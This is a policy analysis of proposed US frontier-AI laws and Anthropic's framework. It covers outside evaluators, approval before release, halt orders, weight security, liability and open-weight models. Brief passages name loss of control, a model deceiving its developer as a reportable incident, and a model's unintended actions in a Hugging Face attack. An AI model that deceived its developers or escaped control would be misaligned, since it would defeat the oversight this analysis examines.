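The June framework would cover a company that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as companies that would be covered. Each company would test its own models and publish a summary of the results. Within six months of the law's passage, it would also have to hire an outside evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports, use the company's most capable models and publish a review. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticize the company freely.

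The bills differ over who should do this work. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private evaluators. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have up to 180 days to write licensing rules and would then license these evaluators, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies' own staff began using them.

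Supporters of private evaluators expect competition to make them good. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes, according to Capitol Releases. But this market would have few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one plan for compulsory testing, counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent. An evaluator with five equal customers would lose a fifth of its business if one left, so it has a strong reason to be lenient.

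Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping". It suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that public money or a common industry fund could pay them. Its October draft had a weaker safeguard. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the draft allowed developers to pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would still have a reason to please developers who might hire them again.

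The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims "still rely entirely on" tests by companies or by vendors they choose. That is a slight exaggeration, since AISI and CAISI also test models, but developers decide how much most outsiders see. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns that giving evaluators access does not guarantee useful results. OpenAI, for example, set the terms of METR's investigation.

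The regulator would not need many evaluators. If five developers each submitted four models a year and each review occupied one team for 30 days, a team could review twelve models a year, so two teams could handle all twenty. If each review took 90 days, the regulator would need five teams. It would be harder to find people who understand both virology and AI, and the regulator would have to compete for them with the companies it oversees.

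Even a well-staffed regulator would lack a quick and reliable test for biological risk. A laboratory trial like Active Site's would take too long for a 30-day review, so the regulator would have to rely on written tests, which have tended to overstate how much AI helps novices in practice. Anthropic's trials with biologists measure something closer to the actual danger, but they are too small to decide a borderline case.

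Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Blocking every flagged model would stop eight dangerous models and nine safe ones, so more than half of the blocks would be mistakes, and two dangerous models would still get through. If a model were blocked only after failing two independent tests of this quality, mistaken blocks would fall from nine to about one, but nearly four dangerous models would get through. Legislators would have to choose between these errors, and none of the sponsors has said publicly how many false alarms would be acceptable.

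### Approval before release

MONITOR is the clearest licensing proposal of the three. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Companies would need approval to release an advanced model, and private evaluators would supply the evidence. Schiff (2026) had backed independent monitors inside AI companies in September, arguing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation could make every company accept them.

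If a company needs approval to release a model, an inconclusive test keeps the model off the market, whereas if the regulator has to justify blocking it, the company can release it. Many results will be inconclusive, since tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out. Requiring approval is therefore safer against catastrophic misuse, but it delays products much more.

A deadline can remove that difference. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes a plan that would let a developer go ahead once the testing period ran out and give the tester no power to stop a release. The plan's testing requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every new model. Legislators could instead pause the deadline whenever the regulator lacks what it needs, but a short-staffed regulator could then delay a release indefinitely.

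FRONTIER is much less strict. According to Hashim and colleagues, it sets no binding federal safety standards, whereas SAFE AI would require models to meet government standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations. SAFE AI is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, but it has just one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, which is far short of the support needed for a majority.

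The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the President signed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. AISI has measured the length of hacking tasks that models can complete as doubling every 8 months at the slower rate and every 4.7 months at the faster one. At those rates, it would grow about fivefold to fourteenfold over the 18 months.

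### Whether the voluntary system already amounts to approval

While Congress debated, the Trump administration set up a voluntary system. An executive order in June 2026 provided for government reviews of up to 30 days for new frontier models. In September, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees it. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the task force used its first meeting to commission a study of cyber, biological and control risks and give one official the job of setting up incident reporting.

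The accord contained four commitments without dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

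Accounts differ on how much power this gives the government. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which implies that companies already need approval, but Stan describes the pledges as voluntary.

Stan is right about the law, because an approval system needs a duty to submit each model and a power to refuse it, and neither the review nor the accord creates a duty to submit. The government has some power to refuse through export controls, which it used to suspend access to Claude Mythos 5 temporarily and could have used without any review. A company that knows this may well wait for the government's consent, so Hashim and colleagues may be right about how companies behave. But no legal standard governs that consent, and a later administration could stop asking companies to seek it.

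Secrecy makes the question hard to settle fully. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit over how little the agencies had disclosed about their testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which discusses how to strengthen Executive Order 14409, argues that nobody should have to rely entirely on trust in institutions to know whether frontier AI systems are safe. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers have ever asked a company to change a model, or whether the company felt free to decline.

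### Orders to halt or withdraw a model

An order to halt lets companies release models by default and gives the government a way to intervene. Anthropic lists four situations in which an agency could act:

- the company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- its evaluator was not qualified or independent enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the company or the evaluator found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

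The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limit access to models already in use. The words "as deployed" seem to describe a model already in use, and the ban covers "further" models, so a company might be able to release the first dangerous model before the agency could act. Use inside the company before release might count as deployment, but the framework does not make this clear.

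Anthropic's October draft set a higher bar for blocking a model. Bot Mutiny reports that the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible, because a court might read a narrow new power as a sign that Congress did not want officials to use broader existing powers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would change the draft.

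Imminence is a poor test for misuse in particular. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous from the day of its release, but an attack also needs an attacker, materials and months of work, so officials could rarely show that one was about to happen. SAFE AI has a similar problem, since its sponsors describe the emergency power as one for "serious and immediate danger". A standard based on what the model would let people do, like SB 1047's "unreasonable risk", suits misuse better.

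The government can start issuing orders to halt quickly because it doesn't need a licensing system first. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary could issue them almost as soon as the bill became law. These orders also work well on hosted models, which a company can switch off for everyone at once. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, members of the House proposed a separate bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. But officials can use these powers only if they know about the danger, so without compulsory testing they depend heavily on companies to report on themselves.

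SAFE AI would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. That power, like the one Amodei proposed over training, is aimed mostly at loss of control. It would reduce misuse only indirectly, by giving testers and defenders more time.

### Protecting the weights

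Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can remove its filters and ignore any order to withdraw it. Security rules therefore apply all the time, regardless of test results.

Anthropic's framework would require a company to have a security program that covers model weights, the computers used to train and run models, and the people with access to them. The company would describe the program publicly in general terms and give the agency details on request. It would also hire people to attack its defenses, then tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether it had fixed them. Protection should match the consequences of a theft, but the framework sets no fixed standard, so two companies with equally dangerous models could protect them very differently.

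Both the framework and the July version of FRONTIER would make a company report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt, but SB 53 does not require this. Anthropic would allow 15 days to report, compared with five under the EU's Code. Fifteen days is too long, because a thief can copy the weights within hours and a company needs little investigation to know they were stolen.

No commercial company can be sure of keeping out a determined state attacker. Outside testing also adds people who could leak or misuse a model, especially if they receive versions without safeguards. Anthropic would hold evaluators to separate security rules, which makes sense but will be expensive for small nonprofits.

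### Liability for harm

Under liability, a developer that is sued must pay for harm if a judge or jury finds it responsible, and the hope is that this prospect will make developers careful. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a new federal right to sue, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). A Senate draft a year later combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

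SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This rule fits the attack on Hugging Face well but is poorly suited to misuse. A model that helps a terrorist does what its user intended, so a court would have to decide whose intention counts.

Two other problems limit liability as a defense against catastrophe. A victim has to show that the model made a difference, which is hard if the attacker also used textbooks and other models. And a company can pay only what it has. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November, so on paper it could cover the $1 trillion outbreak in the lower estimate of danger. A start-up worth $200 million could cover 0.02% of it. The start-up's owners would lose the same amount whether the damage was $200 million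 or $1 trillion, so they have much less reason than society does to prevent the larger disaster.

Liability is more useful alongside other rules. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability would give testing and disclosure duties real consequences, provided that legislators turn the principle into a workable standard. Anthropic says that complying with a federal system should not shield a company from claims under state law. A developer whose license protected it from lawsuits would have little reason to do more than the regulator required.

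### One dangerous model under each system

Suppose a developer tests a new hosted model in March and finds that it would materially help a trained biologist cause mass harm. The developer plans to release the model in April with filters that usually block requests for such help.

| System | Who learns of the result, and when | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state and the public, by the day of release | Only the developer |
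| EU AI Act | The AI Office, before release if the company signed the Code | The European Commission |
| Voluntary US system | Government reviewers, if the developer submits the model | The developer; officials only through other powers |
| Anthropic's June framework | The outside evaluator, at its next review; the public, at release | An agency, possibly only after release |
| Anthropic's October draft | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours of an evaluator finding an imminent risk | The government, if the risk is imminent and large enough |
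| FRONTIER | A licensed evaluator, at the latest in its yearly audit | The Commerce Department |
| MONITOR | An evaluator and the regulator, before release | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators, before staff start using the model | The Commerce Secretary |
| Liability alone | A court, after someone sues | Only the developer |

The entries for the bills describe how they would work once fully in force. Under FRONTIER, a worrying test result might reach the government late. The bill's July version defines a critical safety incident as stolen or improperly accessed weights, harm, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer. Such a result is none of these, so the company would have no incident to report. Policy Gradients lists the power to suspend a model's development or deployment among the bill's provisions, but that power would be of little use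 in April if the yearly audit took place in September.

MONITOR and SAFE AI would give the government the result in time, but officials would still have to decide what to do with it. They would most likely allow a limited release. If evaluators found that the filters worked, the company could offer the filtered version to everyone and the unfiltered one to vetted laboratories, much as Anthropic did voluntarily with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. If the filters failed, the company would have to improve them and try again.

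A strict rule might therefore change little for a careful developer beyond the release date. Most of the benefit would come from its effect on developers that would otherwise skip the test, ignore the result or rely on weak filters. These developers are also the most likely to mislead evaluators, which is a good argument for having evaluators run the tests themselves, as SAFE AI proposes.

### The same model with open weights

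If the developer plans to publish the weights instead, evaluators cannot count on its filters or refusal training, so preventing misuse depends on stopping the release in advance.

SB 53 would require a report on the day an open model is published, when people could already be downloading it. Anthropic's June framework would not prevent the first dangerous release. It would let an agency order changes to a hosted model or restrict access to it afterwards, but the agency could do neither to copies of an open model on private computers. The voluntary US system reportedly does not cover open models. MONITOR and SAFE AI could prevent publication if the developer was under American jurisdiction and the bill covered its model.

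A liability law would also have to settle who counts as the developer once someone has altered the model. A draft statute by Ball, the policy writer who criticized SB 1047, treats anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model as the developer of the new version. That would protect open-source companies from claims over changes other people make. It would also shift responsibility from a company that could pay damages to an attacker who probably could not and who does not expect to be sued.

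The developer may also be Chinese. The estimated pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just under the June framework's threshold and about a tenth of FRONTIER's July threshold of 10^26, so a model of that size could fall outside both. Changing the threshold would not help in practice, because American officials cannot stop a company in Hangzhou from uploading a model they have refused to approve. CAISI would probably test the model after publication, as it did with GLM-5.2, and could then warn hospitals, laboratories and DNA suppliers. The government could also tell American hosting companies not to offer the model, though that would stop only careless attackers.

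Strict American rules would therefore protect the public fully only until a foreign open-weight model caught up.

### Objections to giving a government this power

Officials who can stop a model for safety reasons can also threaten to stop it for other reasons. An administration could approve a friendly company's models quickly and delay a critic's, or make approval depend on how a model answers political questions. This worry is reasonable under the current administration. According to The Next Web, Anthropic was in court in June fighting the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk. Whatever the merits of that dispute, a company in Anthropic's position would have good reason to fear a licensing system run by the same government.

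A task force led by the director of national intelligence would have access to models that can find unknown flaws in everyone's software. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep some of those flaws secret and use them for spying, whereas a civilian regulator would have more reason to get them fixed. The three bills put their regulator in the Commerce Department, which reduces this conflict of interest but leaves the regulator under political control, since the President appoints the Commerce Secretary.

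Anthropic suggests several ways to limit abuse of the agency's power. The agency might have to ask a court to impose any penalty. It could issue temporary orders in cases of imminent danger, but these would lapse unless a judge upheld them. It would have to treat equally capable models alike. It might be allowed to act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk.

The first two limits would reduce safety only slightly if courts moved quickly. The third would reduce it much more. If an evaluator wrongly cleared a model and intelligence agencies learned that a terrorist group was already using it, the regulator could not act on that information unless it could find fault with the evaluation. The advocacy groups behind the September letter to Senate leaders, including ARI (2026), wanted the government, not AI companies, to set the standards, but Anthropic's third limit would leave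 the crucial judgment to companies and the evaluators they engage. A better compromise would let the regulator act on its own evidence but require it to show that evidence to a judge within days.

Defenders of strict rules can also point out that the government has this power even without legislation, as the order on Mythos 5 showed. A law with published criteria, deadlines and appeals would probably restrain a hostile official better than the present arrangement.

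State laws provide another check. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a federal regulator under the industry's influence could not approve a dangerous model for the whole country. California could act on its own if it gained the shutdown power that Newsom proposed in November. But a company that sells one model everywhere might then have to satisfy its most cautious regulator, and a single state could delay a release that every other government had accepted.
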